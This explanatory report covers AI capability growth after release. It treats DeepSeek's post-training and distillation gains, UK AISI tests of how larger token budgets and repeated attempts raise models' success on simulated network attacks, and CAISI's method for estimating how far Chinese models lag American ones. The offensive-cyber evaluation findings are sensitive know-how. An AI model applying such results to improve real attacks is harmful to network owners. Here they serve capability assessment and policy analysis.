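DeepSeek reported the scores below, in percent, for the six releases. The V3.1 and V3.2 scores are for their reasoning modes. V3 and V3-0324 have no reasoning mode, so they are best compared with each other. The figures for the March and May updates come partly from two Microsoft catalogue pages that reproduce DeepSeek's results, *DeepSeek V3 0324* and *DeepSeek R1 0528*.

| Test | V3 | R1 | V3-0324 | R1-0528 | V3.1 | V3.2 |
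|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 39.2 | 79.8 | 59.4 | 91.4 | 93.1 | – |
| AIME 2025 | – | 70.0 | 51.3 | 87.5 | 88.4 | 93.1 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 59.1 | 71.5 | 68.4 | 81.0 | 80.1 | 82.4 |
| MMLU-Pro (general academic subjects) | 75.9 | 84.0 | 81.2 | 85.0 | 84.8 | 85.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (very hard expert questions) | – | – | – | 17.7 | 15.9 | 25.1 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions, no search) | 24.9 | 30.1 | – | 27.8 | – | – |

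Scores in mathematics and science rose quickly until May and more slowly afterwards. The large gain on agent tasks came later. In January, Guo and colleagues reported that R1 could not use tools and was little better than V3 at software engineering, because the checks took so long to run that they had done little reinforcement learning on it. They expected to fix both problems in later versions. In August, DeepSeek used its own scaffold to test models on SWE-bench Verified, a bug-fixing test. V3.1 scored 66.0%, compared with 45.4% for V3-0324 and 44.6% for R1-0528. V3.2 later reached 73.1%.

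An outside tester saw the same pattern. CAISI ran R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 on the same benchmarks, and the results appear in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*. (NIST is the standards agency to which CAISI belongs.)

| Test | R1 | R1-0528 | V3.1 | Better of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking challenges) | 16.7 | 35.5 | 40.0 | 73.5 |
| CVE-Bench (exploiting known software flaws) | 26.7 | 36.0 | 36.7 | 66.7 |
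| SWE-bench Verified | 25.4 | 44.6 | 54.8 | 66.7 |
| GPQA | 72.6 | 81.3 | 79.3 | 86.9 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 58.3 | 73.3 | 77.6 | 91.9 |

R1's score on the hacking challenges more than doubled in four months, with the same architecture and no announced pre-training. This is probably the most important result in the table for a government worried about a rival's cyber capability. CAISI's score for V3.1 on SWE-bench Verified is 11 points below DeepSeek's, which is unsurprising given how much scaffolds can differ.

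Part of the gain from R1 to R1-0528 came from longer answers. The average answer on AIME 2025 grew from 12,000 to 23,000 tokens per question, according to VentureBeat. Longer answers also explain part of the gain from V3.2 to V3.2-Speciale, an experimental version that DeepSeek trained with a weaker penalty on length. V3.2-Speciale scored 85.7% on GPQA, compared with 82.4% for the standard V3.2, but used 16,000 tokens per question instead of 7,000. Training taught these models to make good use of more inference compute, so the effects of training and inference compute are hard to separate.

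### Gains from the original weights and gains from new products

R1's improvement over V3 came entirely from further training of the original base weights, and the spring updates' improvement very probably did too. In principle, anyone who downloaded the base model in December 2024 could have produced similar gains with the published method, enough chips and a suitable set of questions.

V3.1 is harder to classify. DeepSeek credits the model's stronger tool use and agent skills to post-training. But the extra pre-training may also have contributed, because it was meant to help with long inputs, and an agent has to read long records of its own earlier steps. DeepSeek published no version with only one of these changes.

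In September 2025 DeepSeek released an experimental version of V3.2 with the new architecture and gave it the same kind of post-training as the last version of V3.1. The new architecture greatly reduced the computation needed to process long inputs, but the two models performed about equally, so most of the improvement between September and December must have come from post-training. Much of that post-training was reinforcement learning on some 85,000 agent tasks. For the programming tasks, DeepSeek collected bug reports and their fixes from GitHub and had an AI agent set up each piece of software so that a program could run its tests. Liu and colleagues also trained a model only on artificial tasks that used invented tools, and it improved on three tool-use benchmarks it had not trained on. Training only on search and programming did not improve those scores.

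So relatively little of the family's progress in 2025 clearly needed new pre-training. It did need new releases, because a copy of V3 downloaded in December 2024 is no more capable today, in the same scaffold, than it was then.

### Passing the gains to other models

Reinforcement learning on a model of V3's size takes hundreds of chips. Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, takes much less computing power. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned six smaller models on the 800,000 examples they had assembled while making R1, most of them worked solutions in mathematics and programming. The examples contain about 4.3 billion tokens, roughly 0.03% of the number used in V3's pre-training. Two of the six models were versions of Llama, from the American company Meta, and four were versions of Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba. Guo and colleagues report that the distilled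 models reasoned better than the versions that Meta and Alibaba had fine-tuned themselves.

DeepSeek did the same in May 2025 with Qwen 3 8B Base, which Alibaba had released about a month earlier, according to Data Phoenix's *DeepSeek updates its R1 model and releases an efficient distilled 8B version*. Here one company further trained another's released Chinese base model, as Cursor later did with Kimi K2.5. By DeepSeek's figures, the resulting model beat Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on AIME. It could also run on a single GPU with 40 gigabytes of memory, according to *DeepSeek-R1's update leads all open models*. AIME is a narrow test, and a small model that does well on it may be weak elsewhere. Still, an analyst who had tested Alibaba's base model in April would have had no reason to expect this result, because the improvement came from another company's data.

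Distillation can also pass ability between rivals without anyone's consent, since it requires only a model's answers. DeepSeek acknowledges that the web pages in V3's pre-training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models and that V3 may have learned from them indirectly, but denies adding them on purpose. By the end of 2025, DeepSeek was routinely using distillation on its own models. To make V3.2, it trained separate specialists in six fields, including mathematics, programming and search, and then trained the final model on their answers. The final model performed only slightly worse than the specialists, and further reinforcement learning closed the gap.

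### What an analyst could have known in December 2024

An analyst who relied on V3's scores would have rated it roughly equal to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, as DeepSeek did. But on AIME 2024, V3 scored 39.2% and OpenAI's reasoning model o1 scored 79.2%. An estimate based on that test would have put DeepSeek far behind OpenAI, and it would have been out of date within a month, when R1 scored 79.8%.

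The V3 report contained two signs that a stronger model could soon follow. Post-training had used less than 0.2% of the GPU-hours, which left plenty of room for more. DeepSeek had also distilled some of V3's reasoning from a model in the R1 series, so it already had a stronger reasoning model internally. A careful reader could have guessed that DeepSeek would soon give V3's base model the kind of further training OpenAI had used to make o1, and that the result might be about as good as o1. That guess would have been right, but it would have missed the gains on agent tasks, which first showed up clearly in August. The January paper on R1 indicated that those gains were coming, but not how large they would be.

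The analyst's estimate of DeepSeek's position relative to American companies would have held up better, because their scores also rose enormously. A year later, DeepSeek rated V3.2 as similar to GPT-5 on reasoning and slightly behind Gemini 3 Pro, and Liu and colleagues wrote that the gap between open and closed models seemed to be widening. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported a clearer American lead in September 2025, with the best American model tested solving over 20% more software and cyber tasks than V3.1.

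### Whether the returns are running out

Some of the figures suggest diminishing returns. The last stage of R1's training brought only marginal gains in mathematics and code, which Guo and colleagues attribute to the large amount of reinforcement learning in earlier stages. Between R1-0528 and V3.1, reasoning scores barely moved, and a few fell. But DeepSeek designed V3.1 to reach similar answers faster, and AIME scores near 90% leave little room to improve. On Humanity's Last Exam, which left much more room, V3.2 gained 9 points over V3.1. Liu and colleagues report that performance kept improving as they extended reinforcement learning, and they expect further gains from more of it.

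Computing power is a firmer limit. Post-training took less than 0.2% as much computing power as pre-training for V3, about 5.5% for R1 and over 10% for V3.2. If pre-training takes 100 units, tripling post-training from 1 unit raises the total by about 2%, tripling it from 10 raises the total by 18%, and tripling it from 100 doubles the total. From V3.2's level, two more triplings would bring post-training close to the amount used for pre-training. Epoch AI made the same argument about the industry in September 2025, and concluded that post-training could not keep growing at its current rate for much more than a year. After that, further training might still bring gains, but they would take a lot of computing power.

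Further training also did little for factual knowledge. On SimpleQA, R1 scored 5 points higher than V3, but R1-0528 scored 2 points lower than R1. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that V3.2 still knows less about the world than the leading closed models. They attribute this to its smaller total training compute and plan to fix it with more pre-training. For some purposes, giving the model a search engine is a cheaper fix. R1-0528 answered 92.3% of SimpleQA's questions correctly with search and 27.8% without it.

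## More computing power per task: British tests on simulated cyberattacks

Much of the best evidence on how far extra inference compute can improve an unchanged model's results comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models. In the first half of 2026, its researchers gave models token budgets many times larger than testers usually allow and recorded how much further the models got. They relied heavily on simulated cyberattacks, where a program can check whether the model succeeded.

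### The tests

AISI's simpler tests are self-contained puzzles. In each one, the model has to find a weakness in a practice system and use it to retrieve a hidden piece of text, called the flag. The suite has 95 of these tasks in four levels of difficulty, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Some of the experiments below used smaller sets of 71 or 78 tasks. Each task comes with an estimate of how long a human expert would need. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that staff timed experts on over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest.

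The harder tests are cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model must attack in many linked steps. "The Last Ones" imitates a company's network, with about 20 machines in four sections, according to The Decoder. The model starts with access to the network but no passwords, and must complete 32 steps to reach a protected database. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. An earlier paper on the range, *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* by Folkerts, Payne and colleagues (2026), put the time at 14 hours. Testers count the steps a model completes, so they can measure its progress even when a run stalls halfway.

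The Last Ones is easier than an attack on a well-run company because nobody defends the network and the model is not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that a model that completes the range can attack small, weakly defended networks.

Budgets on the ranges go up to 100 million tokens, far more text than a model can take in at once. The total gets this large because the model rereads the record of its work at every step, and testers count those tokens each time. When the record gets too long, the scaffold replaces the older part with a summary the model writes. Gains from extra tokens therefore depend partly on the scaffold, and AISI could not say exactly how much.

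### What larger budgets bought

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from March 2026, describes tests the institute ran with the AI security company Irregular. AISI let models use up to 50 million tokens per attempt. The newest models, from November 2025, made good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than testers typically set, while older models gained less. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, so a tester who stopped at 10 million would have recorded those tasks as beyond the models. The average run cost around $10 and the most expensive less than $60.

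Folkerts and colleagues used the ranges to compare seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at 100 million. Using the extra tokens took no particular skill from the person running the model. The 59% is probably a relative gain in steps completed, because Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 9.8 steps of The Last Ones at 10 million tokens and about 16 at 100 million. GPT-4o, the oldest model, averaged 1.7 steps at 10 million, so eighteen months of new models added about 8 steps at that budget, compared with about 6 from giving Opus 4.6 ten times the tokens.

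No model finished The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens, according to AISI's *More compute, more capability*. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts with budgets of 100 million tokens. Its performance was still rising when the tokens ran out. About a month later, AISI tested a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview (a later saved version of its weights), which finished in 6 of 10 attempts. An outsider who knew only the model's name could not have told whether the improvement came from new weights or a larger budget.

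### Why each doubling adds about the same amount

AISI found that success rates on its narrow tasks rise roughly with the logarithm of the tokens used per attempt. Each doubling of the budget adds about the same number of percentage points:

S(B) = S(B₀) + g × log₂(B / B₀)

Here S(B) is the success rate at budget B, B₀ is a smaller budget that the testers have already tried, and g is the gain per doubling. AISI imagines a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and 30% at 50 million. That is a 25-fold increase in budget, or about 4.6 doublings, so g is about 5.4 percentage points. Doubling the budget again to 100 million tokens would raise the rate to about 35%. Raising the rate from 30% to 55% would take another 25-fold increase, from 50 million to 1.25 billion tokens. The formula can hold only over a limited range, since no success rate can exceed 100%.

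Some tasks require more work than others, which probably explains much of this pattern. For 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 of its own cyber tasks, AISI took the successful run that used the fewest tokens and compared that number with the time a skilled human would need. Token use rose as a power of the human time, with an exponent between 0.7 and 1.0. On this trend, a task that takes a person ten times longer needs five to ten times as many tokens. Individual tasks varied a great deal around the trend, and AISI has tested it only on software and cyber tasks.

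A fixed budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. Suppose that a one-hour task needs 2 million tokens and the cap is 2.5 million. The model can finish that task, but it will fail a ten-hour task that needs at least 10 million tokens, however capable it is. Raising the cap brings slightly longer tasks within reach, so the overall score on a test with tasks of many lengths rises smoothly. Epoch AI's MirrorCode, in which models must rebuild existing programs from scratch, is at the long end of this range. One recent model used up to a billion tokens on MirrorCode work that would have taken a human engineer weeks.

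### How the budget changes a time horizon

Testers estimate a model's time horizon by modelling how its success rate falls as tasks take humans longer, then finding the task length at which that rate crosses a chosen threshold. METR uses 50%. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reports that GPT-4's horizon was 4 minutes on METR's 228 software tasks. AISI prefers a threshold of 80%, which gives a shorter horizon for the same model on the same tasks.

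For its regular series, AISI caps each attempt at 2.5 million tokens and acknowledges that this understates what the best models can do. The cap keeps results comparable over the years. It also keeps the newest models from solving nearly every task, which would leave no decline in success rate to measure. Under this cap, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the leading models' horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 later exceeded that trend.

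AISI then estimated the horizons again at 50 million tokens. At the frontier, the horizon rose from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours, and one other recent model's rose from around 40 minutes to around 4 hours. A sevenfold rise is about 2.8 doublings, which would take 13 months at a rate of one every 4.7 months. Giving a model 20 times as many tokens therefore raised its horizon about as much as a year of new releases would.

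For models released over the previous year, the trend was also about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If horizons were doubling every 4.7 months, a trend 60% steeper would mean doubling about every 2.9 months. Anyone forecasting from the 2.5-million-token results would therefore have expected slower progress than models made with the larger budget.

The 14-hour figure is uncertain. In May 2026 the longest task in the suite was 12 hours, and only six tasks were 8 hours or longer. AISI wrote then that without the cap, success rates were too high for it to calculate a horizon. Its later estimate uses a statistical method that allows for runs that ended at the token limit, but 14 hours still appears to be longer than any task in the suite. The rise from 40 minutes to 4 hours is more reliable because it falls well within the range of the tasks.

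The trend steepened because newer models gain more from extra tokens. *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026) draws a distinction that may help explain this. Some models improve with more computing power only up to the largest amount they used on any one task in training. Others keep improving beyond that point, which Tillman calls "compute extrapolation". Tillman considers this a recent development that laboratories are still learning to produce, and expects better management of long records and teams of cooperating models to extend it. If that is right, a developer's own training runs will not show the model's full ability, because the model never used that much computing power on a task during training.

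AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the suite.

### One long attempt or many short ones

A tester can put a token budget into one long attempt, which gives the model time to explore and correct mistakes, or split it among several shorter ones. Separate attempts can help a great deal even when each is unlikely to succeed.

If a model solves a task in 10% of independent attempts, the chance that k attempts all fail is 0.9ᵏ, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9ᵏ. That is 52% for seven attempts and 90% for 22. At $10 an attempt, 22 attempts would cost $220. A benchmark score of 10% would be accurate for this task, but someone who needs only one success could be fairly confident of getting it in 22 attempts.

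The calculation assumes that somebody can recognise the successful attempt. A program can do this for a flag, or for code with good tests. But if the task is to write a sound military plan, 22 attempts would produce about two good plans and twenty bad ones, and somebody would still have to tell them apart. A second model can act as the judge, but as *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) points out, a trained judge is only a proxy for success.

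The attempts also have to be independent, and a 10% average across a whole test can include tasks that the model never solves. If a model solves half the tasks 20% of the time and the other half never, its average is 10%, but 22 attempts at each task would solve only about half of them. Failed attempts may also have consequences that the simulation leaves out, because The Last Ones has no defenders. A real company's staff might notice the first attempt and block the other 21.

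Each attempt also needs enough tokens to finish the task. With 100 million tokens, a tester could make three attempts at The Last Ones using 33 million tokens each, or ten using 10 million each. None of the ten shorter attempts could have finished, at least with the models AISI had tested by the middle of 2026.

In *When Agents Slow Down* (2026), Liu, Mang and colleagues provide a way to tell when a long attempt is no longer worth continuing. They used open-ended problems, such as packing shapes tightly or making code run faster, where every solution gets a numerical score and the agent can keep improving its solution. They then rated each agent at each token budget on the Elo scale used in chess, where a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1.

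Independent attempts give an exact benchmark on this scale. If one person keeps the best of n attempts and another keeps the best of m, each of the n + m attempts is equally likely to be the best overall. The first person therefore wins with probability n / (n + m). The odds are n to m, which is a lead of 400 × log₁₀(n / m) points. Making ten times as many attempts is worth 400 points on any task. An agent that gains less than 400 points from a tenfold increase in tokens would do better to use those tokens on separate attempts and keep the best one.

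Liu and colleagues ran four agents on 14 problems with up to 100 million tokens each. Several agents beat the 400-point line at small budgets, so their early work helped them later. In the pooled results, all four fell below it at the largest budgets. On one packing problem, dividing 100 million tokens among three attempts scored 264 points more than one long attempt and 355 more than ten short ones. The best human programmers kept improving for days on the same contest problem and eventually overtook the agents. More tokens still improved the agents' solutions throughout the tested range, though the slowdown limited how much they added.

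### Where more tokens helped less

AISI's results on cyberattacks don't carry over to every kind of work. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, ran the broadest comparison, which included AISI's cyber results. They gave six models from OpenAI and Anthropic the same simple scaffold and large budgets on five other benchmarks, with ten attempts at each task. Models could revise and resubmit their answers. In half of the attempts, the program reported whether each answer was right, and in the rest it confirmed only that the answer had been saved.

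The table gives the average gain from raising the usual budget to the experiment's maximum. Where published budgets vary, it starts from the largest.

| Benchmark | Usual budget, in tokens | Largest budget tested | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line work) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 |
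| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 |

The gains on the two programming tests were small because testers already allow large token budgets on them. On SWE-Bench Pro, the experiment less than doubled the usual maximum. AISI found that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on the same two tests by about 25%, but ordinary scores already include most of that gain.

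The limit is clearer on HealthBench, where a budget more than 600 times the usual one added almost nothing to scores. McFadyen and colleagues suggest this may be because the models lack the medical knowledge, the scaffold does not suit the work, or the grading model cannot recognise better answers.

The FrontierMath gain is very uncertain. The experiment used only 12 problems, so each one is worth 8.3 points, and the average gain is between one and two extra problems per model. The problems also came from the public set, so newer models may have seen some of them in training.

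Many attempts ended before the model ran out of tokens, because the experiment stopped an attempt once the model gave essentially the same answer three times in a row. When models got no feedback, this rule ended 92% to 100% of unsolved attempts on SWE-Bench Pro, FrontierMath and HealthBench. A larger token budget would have made little difference to these attempts, but a scaffold that pushed the model to try a new approach might have helped. McFadyen and colleagues therefore regard their results as a conservative minimum.

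Telling a model when its answer was right made the most difference on Humanity's Last Exam, where repeated submissions raised the score by 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 without it. On SWE-Bench Pro, the gains were 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 without it. On the other three tests, feedback made no statistically significant difference to eventual success. Because this feedback can let a model keep guessing until it is right, McFadyen and colleagues removed the multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam.

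Even when a model received no feedback, the researchers gave it credit if any of its answers was right. Someone who had to act on one answer would often do worse. When the researchers counted only the first or last answer, scores fell on most of the tests, most sharply on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

In the cyber tests, models always received confirmation when they succeeded. That is fairly realistic, because a real attacker can usually see whether an attack has worked. Such feedback would be much less realistic in intelligence analysis or long-range planning, where the answer may not be clear for years. AISI expects weaker gains where feedback is absent, late or unreliable. A rival with plenty of computing power might therefore gain much more from it in hacking, programming and mathematics than in judging another government's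 intentions.

McFadyen and colleagues also compared one long attempt with ten shorter attempts that had the same total budget. If any of the ten succeeded, the task counted as solved. Splitting the budget raised the score from 41.7% to 60.6% on Humanity's Last Exam and from 50.1% to 78.4% on HealthBench. On SWE-Bench Pro the score rose only from 67.3% to 70.1%, because each attempt at a programming task needs a lot of tokens to make progress. Newer models generally gained less from splitting the budget, and on FrontierMath the three newest did worse with ten attempts than with one.

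### What the runs cost

The cost of a large token budget depends heavily on the model. An AISI run of 100 million tokens on a cyber range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, according to The Decoder. The price of one Opus run would buy about 70 DeepSeek runs, but more attempts won't help if the model always gets stuck at the same step.

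Irregular proposes comparing models by cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. A model that succeeds in 10% of its $10 attempts has a cost per success of $100. AISI found that as the budget for each attempt grows, this cost first falls, because more attempts reach the end, and then rises, because the extra tokens go to attempts that have already gone wrong. The budget that gives the lowest cost per success is sensible for an ordinary customer, but a state that wants to break into one important network could afford to spend much more on each attempt.

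Falling prices make large token budgets easier to afford each year. If a model needs $1,000 worth of tokens to do a task, few people will use it for that. If the price falls tenfold, the same model can do the task for $100, and the ability may seem new even though the model hasn't changed. An analyst who tests a rival's model only at budgets that are affordable today will miss abilities that become affordable later.

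Better weights can matter more than a larger budget. On December 1, 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results on a harder range, with stronger security and no planted route in. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every completed run, while OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, reported that the typical successful run took GPT-6 Astra 42.6 hours and $429, and GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and $168. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against cyber misuse, so ordinary customers would not get the same results. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said AISI had expected the range to remain unsolved for much longer.

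### What a score at one budget can tell an analyst

A score at one budget shows what a model can do with that many tokens, that scaffold and those rules. A rival with the same budget can probably do at least as well. The score alone doesn't show whether the model was near its limit or whether another $10 would have doubled its success rate.

Testing a model at two or three budgets is much more informative than testing it at one. If the score is still rising at the largest budget, it underestimates the model's ability, and the slope gives a rough idea of how much a tenfold increase would add. If the curve is flat, that is some evidence of a limit, though a better scaffold might raise it. AISI now tests models at several budgets and is trying to define a "minimum informative budget", beyond which more computing power doesn't let a model complete harder tasks. It is also working on ways to predict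 the results of large-budget runs from small-budget ones, but has no established method yet.

Analysts often cannot tell what token budget was used to get a published score. McFadyen and colleagues looked at 61 published sources for the five benchmarks in their main experiment, including developers' own reports, and found no token budget in 42 of them. Two models with the same score may therefore have used very different amounts of computing power.

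For an open-weight model, the analyst can run the missing tests. In July 2026, AISI and CAISI jointly assessed the cyber abilities of the Chinese model Kimi K3 (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). For a closed model, the analyst needs the developer's permission or an ordinary customer account, where safeguards may block the relevant tasks.

A comparison between two models depends on the token budget as well as the scaffold. If the leader's model makes better use of extra tokens than the rival's, a test with a small budget will understate how far the rival would trail in a well-funded operation.

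The resources needed for gains after release are easiest to estimate when the gains come from extra computing power. Under log-linear scaling, each further gain of the same size takes several times more computing power than the last, so a rival can use the largest computing budgets on only a small number of tasks. That number depends on the rival's total stock of chips.

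## How the US government measures a Chinese model's lag: DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2

To estimate how far a rival's AI is behind, a government has to choose test tasks, a scaffold and a token budget, and each choice affects the estimate. In the United States, CAISI makes these estimates. On May 1, 2026, it estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had tested, was about 8 months behind the best American models. On July 8, its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) matched this newer open-weight model from the Beijing company Z.ai with an American model about six months older. In cyber skills, the closest match was only about four months older.

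CAISI uses the same basic procedure for both estimates. It runs many models on a set of tests, combines each model's results into one ability score, and measures the lag from the release of the American model with a similar score.

### From test results to one score

CAISI can't simply average test scores, because the tests differ in difficulty and not every model has taken all of them. It uses item response theory, which psychologists developed for comparing students who sat different exams. Each AI model counts as a student and each task as an exam question. The model has an ability θ, the task has a difficulty δ, and the chance of success is

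p = σ(θ − δ) = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ))

The function σ turns any number into a probability. When a model's ability equals a task's difficulty, its chance of solving the task is 50%. When ability is higher by 1, the chance is 73%, and when ability is lower by 2, it is 12%. CAISI records which models solved which tasks, then uses a program to search for the abilities and difficulties that best fit the record. A model that took mostly hard tests isn't penalised for its low raw scores, because the fit also gives those tasks high difficulties.

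For V4 Pro, CAISI estimated the abilities of 35 models from results on 16 benchmarks. It weighted the five domains equally, and the benchmarks within each domain equally, so that a benchmark with hundreds of tasks doesn't swamp one with thirty. It then converted the abilities to the Elo scale, on which a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of success by 10, so one unit of θ is about 174 points.

This is the simplest version of item response theory. It assumes that a stronger model has the same advantage, measured in odds, on every task. CAISI chose it because it is simple and predicts results well. Real models are more uneven, as the percentage scores below, from the May and July reports, show.

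| Domain | Test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 71 | 46 | 32 | 39 |
| Cyber | ExploitBench (attacks on a browser component) | 41 | – | – | 21 |
| Software | PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 78 | 60 | 44 | 42 |
| Software | SWE-Bench Verified (bug-fixing) | 81 | 79 | 74 | 75 |
| Science | FrontierScience | 79 | 72 | 74 | 75 |
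| Science | GPQA-Diamond | 96 | 91 | 90 | 91 |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 | 79 | 63 | 46 | – |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 100 | 92 | 97 | 99 |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96 | 95 | 96 | 96 |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99 | 94 | 96 | 98 |

V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on FrontierScience and all three mathematics tests, but its overall score was 800, compared with 999 for Opus 4.6 and 1260 for GPT-5.5.

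### What a 460-point gap means

The gap between GPT-5.5 and V4 Pro is 460 points. The odds of success differ by a factor of 10^(460/400), or about 14.

Suppose GPT-5.5 solves a task 90% of the time, so its odds are 9 to 1. Dividing 9 by 14.1 gives V4 Pro odds of 0.64 to 1, or a 39% chance. On a task that GPT-5.5 solves 99% of the time, V4 Pro should succeed about 88% of the time. On one that GPT-5.5 solves half the time, V4 Pro should succeed about 7% of the time.

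The factor of 14 applies to single tasks, and it shrinks when a test mixes easy and hard ones. If GPT-5.5 solves a test's three tasks 99.9%, 90% and 5% of the time, V4 Pro would solve them about 99%, 39% and 0.4% of the time. The average scores would be 65% and 46%, a difference of 19 percentage points, even though the difference on the middle task is 51. So two models 460 points apart can have test scores that look fairly close.

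CAISI gives each of the two scores a margin of error of 28 points. If the errors are independent, the gap is 460 plus or minus about 40. That margin covers the uncertainty of the fit but not the choice of tests, which matters much more.

### From points to months

CAISI judged that V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. GPT-5.5 came out in April 2026, so the American frontier took about eight months to gain 460 points, or about 57 points a month.

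At that rate, a 100-point gain from further training or a better scaffold would cut V4 Pro's lag by 100 / 57, or about 1.7 months, leaving it more than six months behind. This is a rough estimate because it assumes steady progress between only two data points. Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, scored 199 points above V4 Pro. If it was the best American model at the time, the frontier gained only about 33 points a month in the first six months and far more in the last two or three. A 100-point gain would then cut the lag by about three months.

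A gain of 100 points is realistic. CAISI's earlier scores for DeepSeek's R1 and its May 2025 update, converted into odds, imply gains of roughly 75 to 175 points, depending on the test. But DeepSeek took four months to make that update. If V4 Pro gained 100 points over four months while the American frontier kept gaining 57 points a month, the lag would grow from 8 months to about 10 (8 + 4 − 1.7).

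Suppose someone invents a scaffold that adds 100 points to every model, American and Chinese, old and new. V4 Pro and GPT-5 both rise to 900, so the lag is still eight months. But V4 Pro is much more capable in absolute terms. Its success rate on the task it solved 39% of the time rises to 53%. That change matters to someone defending a computer network against V4 Pro, even though a chart of the lag between the two countries would not show it.

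A new scaffold can also shorten the lag without narrowing the gap in scores, because engineers seldom go back and improve old models. If only V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 got the new scaffold, the gap between them would stay at 460 points, but V4 Pro would match an American model released after GPT-5, and its lag would fall to a little over six months. To compare like with like, an analyst would have to retest the old American models with the new scaffold too.

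### Why DeepSeek's own tests implied two months

According to CAISI, DeepSeek's published results put V4 Pro level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. But DeepSeek's technical paper, in a sentence quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, puts V4 Pro about 3 to 6 months behind the leading models. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, considered that gap broadly consistent with estimates of a seven-month American lead.

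Differences in how DeepSeek and CAISI ran the same tests explain little. On GPQA, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports 90.1% for V4 Pro, and CAISI got 90% when it deliberately reproduced the result to check that it was running the model correctly. On SWE-Bench Verified, DeepSeek reports 80.6% for V4 Pro and 80.8% for Opus 4.6, while CAISI found 74% and 79%. V4 Pro's score fell more than Opus 4.6's under CAISI's conditions, but the difference between 74% and 79% is worth only about 50 points if the test is treated as a single task. That is less than a month of American progress, and SWE-Bench Verified is one of nine tests.

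The choice of tests explains much more. V4 Pro trailed Opus 4.6 by 14 to 17 points on CTF-Archive-Diamond, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, none of which are in DeepSeek's paper. On the remaining six tests, V4 Pro led on four and trailed by 1 and 5 points on the other two, so anyone who looked only at those six would put it close to a model from February.

The three harder tests separate the models more clearly than the other six, which leave the leading models little room to score higher than the rest. On the mathematics tests, all the models in the table scored above 90%, so even a vastly better model could add only a few points. Two of the harder tests measure skills that governments worry about, hacking and long software projects. The third, ARC-AGI-2, has a weaker connection to national power, but it counted for a whole domain because it was the only test of abstract reasoning.

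### GLM-5.2 and the separate estimate for cyber

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026. CAISI rated its overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and its cyber ability similar to that of Opus 4.6, from February 2026. The cyber estimate came from a separate fit that used only cyber tests. *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* (Lambert, 2026) argues that a single number for the gap hides which abilities are being compared. An official who had read only the overall figure would have thought GLM-5.2, China's best open-weight model, was two months further behind in hacking than CAISI estimated.

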